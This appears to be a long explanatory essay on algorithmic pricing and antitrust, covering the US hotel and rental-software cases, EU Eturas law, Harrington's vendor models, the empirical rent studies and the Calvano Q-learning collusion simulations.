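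The Las Vegas allegations may also have been ambiguous. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* describes an algorithm that used "the hotels' non-public, commercially sensitive pricing information" to make recommendations, which could mean either ordinary advice or pooling of the hotels' data. Bea found no allegation that Cendyn had used one hotel's confidential data to recommend another's prices.

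The Third Circuit did not require the guests to explain how the software combined the data. It considered that level of detail "neither required nor appropriate" so early in the case, the law firm Foley reports on Mondaq. This is reasonable because customers usually cannot inspect a vendor's code until the parties exchange evidence. However, a vendor that does keep its clients' data separate may have to go through costly litigation to prove it.

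#### Acceptance and overrides

Both groups of guests alleged that hotels accepted about 90% of the software's price recommendations. In the Las Vegas case, this figure came from Cendyn's marketing, and the court had no record of the defendants' own acceptance rate. Judge Bea suggested that a hotel might accept many recommendations because it trusted them or wanted to save effort. The Third Circuit thought the same rate, together with the other allegations, supported an inference of agreement.

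A 90% acceptance rate is weak evidence of an agreement by itself, because a hotel would accept most recommendations whether it was following good advice or keeping a promise to its rivals. It would be more useful to know whether hotels charged more or less than recommended in the other 10% of cases. If they usually charged less, they were probably still competing on price, whereas usually charging more would be little evidence of competition.

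The allegations about overrides were stronger in Atlantic City. The Las Vegas guests said that an employee needed permission to override GuestRev, but not who had permission or how hard it was to get. The Atlantic City guests alleged that hotels were to use a special override only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and that the software scored each hotel on how often it overrode recommendations. These details come from the law firm Arnold & Porter's comparison of the two rulings on Mondaq.

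Such a score could have an innocent purpose, since a hotel's owner might want to know whether its managers are ignoring good advice. It could also help maintain a cartel by identifying hotels that cut their prices, but only if the vendor or the other hotels saw the scores and responded to them. The Third Circuit accepted that pricing software could let competitors detect departures from a common price in real time.

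The hotels' argument that they kept the final say over their prices did not defeat the claim, according to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*. This is consistent with *Gibson*, where Bea also recognised that competitors can agree to follow non-binding recommendations.

#### Adoption over 14 years

The first Atlantic City hotel to use the software signed up 14 years before the last. The trial judge thought this gap counted against a conspiracy, because competitors who had agreed to buy a product would probably have bought it around the same time. The Third Circuit considered it enough that all the hotels used the software to set prices during the period of the alleged conspiracy.

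When competitors adopt the same pricing software years apart, their decisions to adopt it are poor evidence of an agreement. The gap does not rule one out, since a firm can join a cartel years after it begins. In Las Vegas, Caesars began using an early version of the software in late 2004, Wynn followed in 2008, and the last of the hotels had it by 2014. Caesars could hardly have relied in 2004 on what its rivals would buy ten years later, so plaintiffs need evidence that the hotels came to rely on each other's use of the software once they all had it.

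#### Higher rates and emptier hotels

The Atlantic City guests alleged that room rates rose while occupancy fell. The Third Circuit found this suspicious because casinos profit from gambling as well as from rooms, so an empty room costs them more than it costs an ordinary hotel. The guests called the new pricing a "stark change" from years of low rates meant to attract gamblers, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion.

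Suppose a hotel can fill 70 rooms at $200 or 90 rooms at $160, and each occupied room costs it $40. It earns $11,200 at the higher rate and $10,800 at the lower one, so an ordinary hotel would charge $200. If the guests in each room also bring in $100 of gambling profit, the hotel earns $18,200 at the higher rate and $19,800 at the lower one, so a casino would do better to charge $160. If all the casinos charge $200, each may be giving up profit because it expects its rivals to keep rates high too.

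This inference depends on how much the guests gamble. In the example, the higher rate is more profitable if gambling brings in less than $20 per room. A casino could therefore have raised its rates independently if its guests had started gambling less. Higher costs or a renovation could also explain an increase. The court did not have to rule out these explanations at this stage, but the guests will have to address them when they present evidence.

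The Las Vegas guests had made a similar argument, saying that Cendyn's software led hotels to seek higher profit instead of higher occupancy. Bea replied that firms normally try to maximise profit. He had to assume the hotels were acting independently, whereas the Third Circuit was asking whether similar behaviour might be a sign of an agreement.

#### How the court inferred a rim

The court found it plausible that the hotels had agreed with one another, forming the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. It relied on the guests' allegations that each hotel knew the recommendations it received drew on nonpublic data from all the software's users, and that each used the software to set its rates while "knowing that their competitors would not lower their room rates to take market share".

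In the Toys "R" Us case, the retailer carried assurances from one manufacturer to another. The Atlantic City hotels would have got their assurance less directly, by understanding how the software worked and seeing that their competitors used it. The guests also offered other circumstantial evidence, including industry events and the vendor's talks against "price wars" (Morgan Lewis, *Cornish-Adebiyi*, 2026).

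The hotels warned that a ruling against them could make it illegal for an industry to use common software. The court replied that the guests had alleged more than the use of identical spreadsheets or pricing formulas, because they claimed the hotels had also exchanged nonpublic information through the software. It added that even an exchange of information between competitors is not illegal per se. The court relied on the allegation that this exchange helped the hotels collude, with Cendyn acting as a single decision-maker for most of the market.

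### Do the two rulings conflict?

Some lawyers see a circuit split, a disagreement between federal appeals courts about the law. Crowell, a law firm, writes on Mondaq that the Third Circuit "deepened an emerging circuit split". Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, suggest that the ruling could lead to Supreme Court review. Arnold & Porter, comparing the decisions on Mondaq, instead calls them "largely reconcilable" because the two groups of guests alleged different facts and pursued different claims on appeal.

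Arnold & Porter's reading fits the decisions better. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a hub-and-spoke claim with pooled data could succeed, and Judge Bea said that shared confidential information might change his analysis. The Third Circuit did not hold that separate licences with one vendor were enough.

The opinions differ in emphasis. Bea wrote that a hotel may lawfully choose Cendyn's software even if it knows its competitors use it. The Third Circuit gave more weight to what hotels knew about each other, though it also relied on the pooled data. The courts would clearly conflict if the Ninth Circuit rejected a hub-and-spoke claim with allegations like those in the Atlantic City case.

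The US Justice Department may go further than either court. According to Crowell's article on Mondaq, the department argues in its case against the landlord Willow Bridge that competitors can violate the Sherman Act by adopting and using a common pricing tool, even if they never contact each other directly. Willow Bridge agreed to settle, so no court has tested that argument against it at trial.

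In October 2025, the American Antitrust Institute supported rehearing the Las Vegas guests' case before a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, but the ruling stood. The guests then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether agreements between a pricing vendor and competing firms are "categorically exempt" from the rule of reason, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* explains. The Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Law360's *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. That refusal, which came three months before the Third Circuit's decision, does not mean that the Court agreed with the Ninth Circuit.

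The Atlantic City hotels can also ask for Supreme Court review. The deadline is normally 90 days after the ruling, which is 27 October 2026, but an extension or a rehearing request can move it. The Court might prefer to wait, because the guests have not yet had to prove any of their allegations.

### Yardi's software and the evidence about how it worked

Two cases about Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, show how much evidence can change a court's view of shared pricing software. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems* (2024), a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss renters' claim that Yardi had invited landlords to give it confidential data in return for recommendations that would raise rents. The judge held that landlords who accepted the invitation, knowing that their competitors were doing the same, could plausibly have joined a conspiracy. He also held that the per se rule applied, because the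 renters had alleged price fixing among competitors.

The judge in the renters' case against RealPage in Nashville had chosen the rule of reason a year earlier, though he too let the case continue. The choice matters to the landlords because only the rule of reason lets them argue that the software reduced vacancies or had little effect on rents.

A California state court reached a different result in *Mach v. Yardi Systems* (2025), where it ruled on evidence rather than allegations alone. The evidence showed that Yardi's software did not use one landlord's confidential data to recommend another's rents. The judge granted Yardi summary judgment, which means the evidence left nothing for a trial to decide.

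*Mach* was decided on evidence of how the software worked, whereas *Gibson*, *Cornish-Adebiyi* and *Duffy* were decided on allegations. It also shows that plaintiffs who win on their allegations, as the hotel guests did in the Atlantic City case, can still lose on the evidence. If Cendyn can prove that it kept each hotel's data separate, the guests will lose the allegation on which the Third Circuit relied most heavily and will need other evidence that the hotels agreed to follow the software.

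### A message to travel agencies in Lithuania

European Union law can apply to shared pricing software without proof of an agreement, because it also forbids "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly coordinate their behaviour without quite reaching an agreement. The EU Court of Justice explained how this ban applies to a common computer system in *Eturas* (2016).

Lithuanian travel agencies used a booking system called E-TURAS to sell holidays online. In August 2009, the system's administrator told them in a message that it would limit online discounts to between 0% and 3%, then changed the system to apply the limit. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but they had to take extra technical steps to do so, an obstacle similar to the alleged override rules in Atlantic City. Lithuania's competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in an illegal scheme. Some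 of them said they had never read the message.

The Court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about the limit. A national court could infer knowledge if other consistent evidence supported it, but the agency had to have a chance to show otherwise. The court could presume that an agency that knew had taken part, unless the agency publicly distanced itself, reported the scheme to the authorities or offered other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts. Because an agency might not know who else had received the message, a clear objection to the administrator could be enough.

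In both *Eturas* and *Cornish-Adebiyi*, much depends on what a firm knew when it continued to use the system. But the message in *Eturas* announced a specific limit on discounts, whereas the Atlantic City guests in *Cornish-Adebiyi* had to infer a common plan from changing price recommendations. US law also has no equivalent to the presumption in *Eturas* that a firm joined a scheme if it knew about it and didn't object.

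### Facts that make an agreement more plausible

Competitors can lawfully buy the same software, even if they know about each other's choice. The following facts make it more likely that a US court will let a price-fixing claim proceed:

- Competitors discuss whether to adopt the software or follow its recommendations. This is the most direct evidence of a rim, and it matters even if the recommendations are not binding.
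- The vendor uses one client's nonpublic data to recommend prices to its competitors, and the clients know this.
- Clients accept most recommendations, and the vendor makes it difficult to reject them or keeps track of who does.
- Firms charge prices that would be unprofitable unless their competitors kept prices high too, such as a casino raising its rates while its rooms stand empty.
- The software sets prices for most of the market, and the vendor encourages clients to believe that their competitors will not undercut them.

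## Can a shared vendor raise prices without an agreement, and did rents rise because of one?

A company that sells pricing software to hotels earns its money from licences rather than rooms. The economist Joseph Harrington has built several models around this difference. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), the vendor designs its algorithm only to maximise licence income, and each firm decides independently whether to buy it. Harrington found that, in the model, the vendor's design would make prices vary more but leave the average price at the competitive level. This differs from the UK competition authority's earlier warning that one algorithm used across an industry could raise prices.

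### Why a vendor might not raise the average price

Suppose many similar hotels compete and have no running costs. Each night, a hotel sells

a − p + P/2

rooms, where p is its own price, P is the average price of its rivals and a is the strength of demand. Half of all nights are weak, with a = 120, and half are strong, with a = 180. Only software can tell them apart in advance. A hotel without software has to charge the same price every night, and the competitive price is $100. It sells 70 rooms on a weak night and 130 on a strong one, and earns $10,000 a night on average.

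Now suppose all the hotels use software. If each hotel designed its own, they would charge $80 on weak nights and $120 on strong ones. A single vendor supplying them all would choose $70 and $130. On a strong night, a hotel can charge more if its rivals do too. The vendor takes this into account because it sets every hotel's price, whereas a hotel designing its own software takes its rivals' prices as given.

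The average is still $100. The vendor could set higher prices, but the most it can charge for a licence is the difference between what a hotel earns with the software and what it would earn without it.

| Vendor's prices on weak and strong nights | Hotel's average profit with the software | Hotel's average profit if it alone refuses | Most it would pay per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 and $130 | $10,450 | $10,000 | $450 |
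| $80 and $140 | $10,900 | $10,506 | $394 |
| $120 and $180 (monopoly) | $11,700 | $12,656 | Nothing |

Higher prices make using the software more profitable, but refusing it becomes even more profitable because a hotel that refuses can undercut all the others. If the others charged the monopoly prices, that hotel would charge $112.50 every night and earn more than any of the vendor's customers.

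Guests can still be worse off, even though each hotel sells 200 rooms in total over one weak and one strong night whether it charges a single price, designs its own software or uses the vendor's. With either kind of software, more guests stay on the expensive night, so the average guest pays $104 under the hotels' own software and $104.50 under the vendor's, compared with $100 under the single price. Harrington found that this harm is greater when the products are more alike. If firms selling near-identical products designed their own software, they would keep prices close to cost, while the vendor's prices would still follow demand.

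The example has many hotels, as in Harrington's later models. The 2022 model has two sellers and leads to the same design if demand varies enough. Harrington also assumes that the vendor charges a fixed fee and cannot make the prices its software sets depend on whether a rival has bought the software. He points out that a vendor paid out of its clients' profits could act as a cartel manager.

The result is not settled even in Harrington's own work. In an earlier working paper, *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (2020), he found that a vendor's algorithm harms competition even if only one firm adopts it, and that the harm grows as more firms do. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, he writes that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices without its clients' support or knowledge. The models with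 no increase in the average price therefore show only that a shared vendor does not necessarily raise it.

### If hotels can ignore the recommendations

In the 2022 model, hotels that buy the software have to charge its prices. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, let hotels override those prices. In the example, if every other hotel charges $130 on a strong night, a hotel that has seen the recommendation earns about $56 more by charging $122.50. On a weak night, it earns about $56 more by charging $77.50 instead of $70.

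The vendor can discourage this by refusing to serve a hotel that overrides its recommendations. The threat works only if the hotel has something to lose, so the vendor has to charge a little less than the hotel would be willing to pay. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the vendor recommends prices of about $71 and $129 and charges about $444 a night. Each hotel is then about $5 a night better off than without the software. If hotels cared only about the present, the vendor would have to recommend the $80 and $120 they would choose for themselves.

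In this model, pressure to follow the recommendations does not raise the average price, which is $100 in all these cases. But a cartel manager could use the same threat to enforce a monopoly price. A vendor might therefore penalize overrides whether its recommendations are competitive or not.

### A test for an agreement to adopt

The vendor's incentives change if the hotels agree to adopt the software together. In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (2024), Harrington considers a group of firms that will adopt the software only if all of them do. A hotel in this group can't refuse the software and undercut hotels that use it, because if one hotel refuses, none of them adopt it. The vendor can then charge the most for its software by designing it to maximise the group's combined profit.

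The table gives average prices in the hotel example. The hotels can charge the monopoly price of $150 only if all of them join, because any outsiders would undercut the members.

| Share of hotels that adopt | Independent adoption: all hotels | Agreed adoption: adopters | Agreed adoption: non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $100 | $107 | $101 |
| 50% | $100 | $117 | $102 |
| 75% | $100 | $131 | $106 |
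| 100% | $100 | $150 | – |

Harrington proposes testing for an agreement by checking whether adopters' average price rises with the share of firms that adopt. He finds two other signs less reliable. An agreement should also raise non-adopters' prices, but these firms may take time to respond. Adopters should charge more than non-adopters under an agreement, but they may not if firms with low costs are more likely to adopt.

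Firms could reach such an agreement by talking to each other or through the vendor. The vendor could also offer a contract that takes effect only if enough competitors sign, or a fee that falls as more of them sign. Harrington regards the conditional contract as an invitation to collude, which a firm accepts by signing. He also argues that firms that paid for software they knew would reduce competition are more culpable than the Lithuanian travel agencies in *Eturas*, where the booking system's administrator set the discount limit.

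A court would have to apply the test with care. In the hotel example with independent adoption, the price on strong nights rises from $120 to $130 as adoption goes from half the hotels to all of them, because the vendor's prices swing more when it has more clients. An economist who had data only from strong nights would wrongly infer an agreement. If firms with higher costs tend to adopt later, adopters' average price may also rise for that reason alone. And the test would miss a cartel that already included every firm in the market, adopters and non-adopters alike, because the price would be at the monopoly level however many firms had adopted the software.

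The test's greatest weakness is its assumption that a vendor would not raise the average price without an agreement. If a vendor can profit by doing so, as Harrington suggests elsewhere, adopters' prices could rise with adoption even though each firm decided independently. The test would then detect harm to customers but not a violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Harrington offers the test as a plus factor, to be used with other evidence, and calls for research on whether it holds in other models. He also discloses that a defendant in litigation over hotel software retained him after he began the study, and that the litigation did not fund it.

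### Data, objective, rule and pressure

Pooled data can change prices without coordination. A vendor that sees tenants across a city turning down renewal offers can recommend lower rents sooner than a landlord who sees only one building. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, call this the "information effect" and set out to separate it from a "collusion effect". They argue that recent antitrust actions have treated data pooling as price fixing, although it may change firms' prices without collusion. Pooling can also help a cartel by exposing members' secret discounts.

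The rents that a vendor's software recommends depend on whether it aims to maximise each landlord's own profit or the landlords' joint profit. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), a study of US apartments, finds that if a typical building raises its rent by 1%, demand for its apartments falls by about 3.3%, partly because some tenants move to other buildings in the study. If all the buildings raise their rents by 1%, total demand for them falls by only about 1.3%. An algorithm that uses the first figure maximises one landlord's profit, while one that uses the second maximises joint profit and recommends a higher rent. Calder-Wang and Kim could not see which kind of figure RealPage used.

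In Harrington's models, competitors can use a common rule and still charge competitive prices on average. In the hotel example, the hotels raise and lower their prices together, but the vendor has no reason to raise the average. It is therefore hard to tell from parallel price movements whether prices are too high.

Pressure to follow recommendations affects how much the vendor's design influences the prices customers pay. According to press reports that Calder-Wang and Kim cite, landlords accepted 80% to 90% of RealPage's recommended rents. RealPage puts the share at under half.

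### How software users set rents in recession and recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim used Moody's yearly records of rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. The records cover the 50 largest metropolitan markets and, by 2019, 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They searched old conference surveys, the vendors' announcements and social media to find out which management companies had bought pricing software and when. By 2019, the companies they identified as users managed 34% of the apartments and included the 20 largest management companies.

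This measure of adoption has some errors because the records name only the company that managed each building in 2019. A building may therefore count as a user in years when a different company ran it. Still, the total of 2.42 million apartments in these markets is close to the figure of about 2.55 million that RealPage's own disclosures imply.

Landlords and vendors say the software helps because it responds faster to demand. AAMD's *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, a landlord association's defence, says the software recommends lower rents when apartments stand empty for longer and higher rents when they fill quickly. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out which patterns in the data would distinguish this explanation from joint pricing.

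| Comparison | If the software only responds faster | If its users price jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Users have lower rents and fuller buildings | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings |
| Users and non-users in a boom | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings |
| Users in areas with more or fewer other users | Rents and occupancy rise or fall together | Rents are higher and occupancy lower where there are more users |

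During the recession of 2008 to 2010, users charged lower rents and had fuller buildings than non-users in the same city and price range. During the recovery, especially after 2013, they charged higher rents and had emptier buildings. Users also cut rents more, relative to non-users, in cities where unemployment rose more or household incomes fell further.

Companies that buy the software may differ from those that do not, so the researchers also predicted each building's adoption from the software's popularity in the other cities where its manager operated. They reasoned that conditions in those cities should not directly affect rents at the building. The results were similar.

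Joint pricing alone can't explain the lower rents in the recession, so they are strong evidence that the software responds faster to demand. The higher rents in the recovery are much less informative, since both explanations predict them. A landlord who points to rent cuts in 2009 has shown that the software was useful, but not that its users were competing.

### Were users of the same software pricing jointly?

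Comparing areas distinguishes the two explanations better. Within the same city and price range, landlords charged higher rents and had more vacancies in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software. The pattern held in nearly every year and was clearer across small census areas than across postcodes.

Faster response alone cannot produce this pattern. The popularity of these neighbourhoods is also a poor explanation, since strong demand would usually raise both rents and occupancy. Higher costs could still explain it, because a landlord whose costs rise may charge more and accept more vacancies. Calder-Wang and Kim think a building's costs are unlikely to depend on which software its neighbours buy, but they cannot rule that out.

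They therefore modelled renters' choices in ten cities, including Atlanta, Dallas and Seattle, and used the model to test how landlords set rents. Suppose an apartment rents for $2,000. If the landlord considers only its own profit, the model might imply a mark-up of $600 and therefore a cost of $1,400. If it also considers the profits of other users of the same software, the mark-up might be $625 and the cost $1,375. Nobody observes the cost directly, but it should not depend on how closely nearby buildings compete with this one. If the costs implied by one explanation vary with that competition, part of those implied costs is probably mark-up.

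The test favoured joint pricing over independent pricing among users of YieldStar and, separately, among users of LRO, which belonged to another company until RealPage bought it in December 2017. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups before the purchase. The neighbourhood comparison also showed no significant link between the rents of one product's users and how many of their neighbours used the other product.

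The Justice Department acknowledges in its complaint that LRO did not need the same type or quantity of competitors' nonpublic data as YieldStar. If LRO users still priced jointly, pooled transaction data cannot fully explain the coordination, and a common objective or rule may have mattered more. The settlement's limits on nonpublic data would then have addressed only part of the problem.

One result fits joint pricing less well. RealPage's purchase of LRO brought most of the market's users under one vendor. Under joint pricing, this should have raised rents most in areas where the two products had been evenly matched, but Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant change in rents or occupancy. They attribute this to RealPage keeping the two products and their databases separate, but acknowledge that the result is also consistent with no joint pricing.

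The test also compares only two explanations at a time, so joint pricing can fit the data better than independent pricing without being an accurate account of the market. It cannot show that there was an agreement. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms, and by "coordination" they mean only that mark-ups are at the level that maximises joint profit. A landlord could have accepted such a rent without knowing how the software had calculated it.

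### Twenty-five dollars or seventy?

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing raised the average mark-up by $25 per apartment per month in 2019. They apply this to 4.2 million apartments nationwide and report a total of about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for that many apartments comes to $1.26 billion. The $25 excludes the effect of faster response, which lowered users' rents in the recession and raised them in the recovery.

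The estimate is small partly because landlords in the study face so much outside competition. Of every ten tenants who leave one of these buildings because of its rent, about eight choose housing outside the data. The others move to another building in the data, and most of those buildings do not use the same software. A landlord therefore gains little when other users of the software charge higher rents.

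According to a PYMNTS article that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, a nearly full building can't take in many tenants who leave a more expensive rival, and a landlord may have good reason to keep an apartment empty for a while in the hope of a better offer. Vacancies alone are therefore weak evidence of joint pricing, in apartments as in hotels.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a much higher estimate in December 2024. Its report, *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), put the cost of coordination at $3.8 billion in 2023, with an average of $70 a month for each apartment priced with the software, and described its estimate as "likely a lower bound". The figure for Atlanta was $181 a month, according to Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Atlanta renters* (2024).

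The Council of Economic Advisers assumed, without testing it, that landlords were coordinating, and calculated what this would cost. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes two elasticities from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's study: −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for the whole market. It then places each group of software users between these values according to the group's share of local apartments.

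For example, if a quarter of a city's apartments use the software, the elasticity is a quarter of the way from −4.79 to −1.93, or about −4.08. A standard rule sets the mark-up, as a share of the price, at 1 divided by the size of the elasticity. If costs stay the same, the rent that maximises profit is then about 5% higher than for a landlord acting alone. The Council acknowledges that it treats the elasticities as fixed, although in theory they should change with rents and with how other landlords respond.

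In their 2026 draft, Calder-Wang and Kim revised the elasticities to −3.26 and −1.30. The same calculation then gives an increase of about 8%, so the revision does not explain why the Council's estimate is higher than theirs. The Council's method probably matters more. It counted YieldStar and LRO users together when calculating the software's share, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim found joint pricing only within each group. It also used a simple formula, while they modelled which buildings compete, and it studied 2023 instead of 2019.

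Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024) reports that RealPage complained the Council had never contacted it. The stronger objection is that $70 is a lower bound only if the landlords were coordinating, since otherwise the cost of coordination was zero.

The $25 estimate has better support because Calder-Wang and Kim tested for joint pricing before calculating its cost. But their data end in 2019, before RealPage launched AIRM and before several cities restricted rent-setting software. Their study therefore cannot show how AIRM affected rents, or whether rents fell after those restrictions or the federal settlement.

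## How do separately built algorithms learn to keep prices high?

Landlords who use RealPage share a software vendor, as do hotels that use Cendyn. Firms that each run their own pricing program have no such link, so their programs can coordinate only by reacting to the prices they observe. Calvano and colleagues tested whether this happens with Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation and updates those estimates from experience.

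Researchers chose Q-learning because computer scientists use it widely and it has only a few settings, each with a clear economic meaning. Little is known about the pricing software firms use. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, thinks firms are unlikely to rely on Q-learning alone and treats it as a proof of concept.

A single Q-learning program in a stable environment will, under certain conditions, learn the best strategy. This is no longer guaranteed when a rival is also learning, because the best price shifts as the rival's price changes. Researchers could not predict from theory what two such programs would do, so they ran simulations.

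### The market and the list of prices

Two firms compete in the market described at the start, with logit demand and a cost of 1 per unit. With two firms instead of four, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each firm earns 0.223 a round at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

Q-learning needs a finite list of choices, so the programs pick from 15 evenly spaced prices. The list starts below the competitive price and ends above the monopoly price, in each case by a tenth of the gap between the two, so it runs from 1.43 to 1.97 in steps of just under 0.04. The programs start with no information about demand or about which of these prices is competitive.

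In each round, a program's only record of the past is the state, which is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous round. Each firm can choose any of 15 prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states, and the program's table of estimates has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries, one for each price in each state. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total discounted profit from charging p in state s and choosing the best available price from then on.

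### How an estimate changes

After each round, the program updates one entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit the firm has just earned, and s′ is the new state, which is the two prices the firms have just charged. max Q(s′, p′) is the highest estimate in the table for the new state, over all 15 possible next prices p′. The discount factor δ is 0.95. The learning rate α is the weight on new experience, ranging from 0, where the program would learn nothing, to 1, where it would discard everything it had learned before.

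Suppose both firms have been charging 1.78, which earns each of them 0.322 a round. Earning that forever would be worth 0.322/0.05, or about 6.45. The program's estimate for cutting its price to 1.62 in this state is a little higher, at 6.50, so it cuts. Its rival stays at 1.78 for that round, and the program earns 0.354.

The new state is (1.62, 1.78). Suppose the highest estimate for that state is only 6.20, because on earlier visits the rival responded with a low price. With α at 0.15, the update is

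0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 5.525 + 0.937 = 6.46.

The estimate is still above 6.45, so the program would cut again the next time it reached this state. If the same thing happened, the estimate would fall to 6.43, and the program would then keep its price at 1.78. The estimates in this example are invented, but the profits follow from the demand formula. The program stops undercutting because the state that follows a price cut has proved less profitable, although nothing in the program refers to cooperation or the rival's intentions.

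### Random exploration and the stopping rule

A program that always charged the price with the highest estimate might never discover a better one. Each program therefore sometimes picks a price at random, with probability

ε = e^(−βt),

where t is the number of rounds so far and β controls how quickly the experimenting dies out. At the start, every price is random. With β at 0.000004, the setting the researchers studied most closely, the probability is 67% after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and less than 2% after a million. Random choices alone take the program to each entry about 20 times on average. More exploration gives a program better estimates, but it also makes its behaviour harder for the rival to learn.

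The researchers initially filled each entry in the table with the discounted profit the firm would earn at that entry's price if its rival chose prices at random forever. They also drew the first state at random.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Firms | 2 |
| Prices to choose from | 15, from 1.43 to 1.97 |
| Memory | Both firms' prices in the last round |
| Discount factor δ | 0.95 |
| Learning rate α | 0.15 (range tested: 0.025 to 0.25) |
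| Exploration parameter β | 0.000004 (range tested: up to 0.00002) |
| Sessions for each pair of α and β | 1,000 |
| End of a session | No change in either program's preferred price in any state for 100,000 rounds |
| Maximum length | 1 billion rounds |

In nearly all sessions, the programs settled before time ran out. Settling took from about 400,000 rounds with little exploration to several million with a lot, and averaged 850,000 in the middle of the tested range. A firm that changed its price every five minutes would need about eight years to complete 850,000 rounds, and *Artificial Collusion* argues that collusion on such timescales is irrelevant to a firm. But profits began to rise well before the programs settled.

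### Where prices settled

Calvano and colleagues tested 100 values of α with 100 values of β. Across these combinations, the average collusion index Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90, so the programs captured most of the extra profit a monopolist could have made. With the settings in the table, the average was 0.85. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price. For example, if both firms charge 1.78, Δ is 0.87.

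In 28% of sessions with these settings, both firms ended up charging the same price in every round. In another 37%, each firm kept to a constant price, but the two prices differed. In the rest, their prices repeated in a cycle, usually two rounds long. The researchers think many of the short cycles arose because the price the programs were moving toward fell between two prices on the list.

The researchers tested whether high prices were a mistake that a better program would correct. They held one program's final strategy fixed and calculated the best possible strategy against it. In about half the sessions, neither program could have earned more by changing its behaviour. Across all sessions, the average loss from not playing the best strategy was only 0.2%, though it was close to 2% in states the programs rarely reached. A better program would still have gained little by exploiting one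 that had finished learning.

### The forced price cut

In the most important test, after the programs had settled on their strategies, the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival for a single round. The rival kept following the strategy it had learned, and the program that had been forced to cut returned to its own learned strategy in the next round.

On average, the rival lowered its price in the next round. Both prices then rose gradually, in most cases returning to their old level after five to seven rounds. Economists call the low-price phase a punishment, although neither program has a concept of punishment.

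In sessions where both firms had settled at 1.78, the rival's next price after a forced cut was about 1.54, whether the cut had been to 1.74 or to 1.43. The program that had made the cut charged about 1.55 in that round, so it lowered its price further after a small cut and raised it after a large one.

Cutting the price was unprofitable because the firm lost more in later rounds than it gained at first. A firm that cuts from 1.78 to 1.62 while its rival stays put gains about 0.03 in that round. If both then charge 1.55, each earns about 0.25, which is 0.07 less than before the cut. That one-round loss is more than twice the initial gain, and the firm loses more while prices climb back. In the simulations, a forced cut from 1.78 reduced the firm's total discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average. Across all sessions, cutting to the price that was most profitable in the short run was unprofitable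 overall more than 95% of the time.

This is much milder than the grim trigger strategy in the earlier calculation, where one price cut leads to competitive prices forever. A program with one round of memory could follow that strategy by charging a high price only after a round in which both prices were high. A single cut would then keep prices low permanently, since each low-price round would lead to another. The researchers never saw this. They explain that programs that experiment at random would soon set off such a price war by accident and then be stuck in it. In 92% of sessions, the strategies that did emerge would bring the programs back to their usual prices from any of the 225 states.

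### Why the response is better evidence than the price

Two programs can charge high prices because each has learned that undercutting leads to a price war, or because neither has learned that undercutting is profitable. Customers pay the same either way, but Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues point out in an earlier working paper that better software should bring prices down if the programs are failing to learn, and could make the problem worse if they are colluding.

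Economists therefore reserve the word collusion for high prices that depend on the threat of punishment. In a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning programs chose how much to produce, and they produced less than competitive firms would, which raises prices. But they produced even less when they had no memory and so could not have punished anyone. Calvano and colleagues note that this raises doubts about whether the programs were colluding.

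They ran similar checks on their own programs. A program that gives no weight to future profit is not deterred by punishment, and a program that has no record of past prices cannot punish. Δ fell to a low level in both cases, which suggests that poor learning did not cause the high prices, since it should have raised prices here too. Δ was 0.16 when δ was 0.35 and rose slightly as δ fell further, which the researchers attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. Some of the remaining Δ came from the price list, which does not include the exact competitive price. Programs that settled on the next price up would have a Δ of about 0.12.

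The program that was forced to cut its price charged a low price again in the next round, even though the last price it had observed from its rival was still high. The rival's own price cut might only have been a way to win back customers, but that motive would give the first program no reason to charge a low price until it had observed the rival doing so, one round later. The first program's learned strategy therefore responded to its own price cut as well as to the rival's behaviour, which makes sense if a price war was coming.

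After a small price cut, both prices fell below the cut price before recovering, which would not happen if they were just drifting back to their resting point. Punishments were also harsher under the learning settings that led to higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

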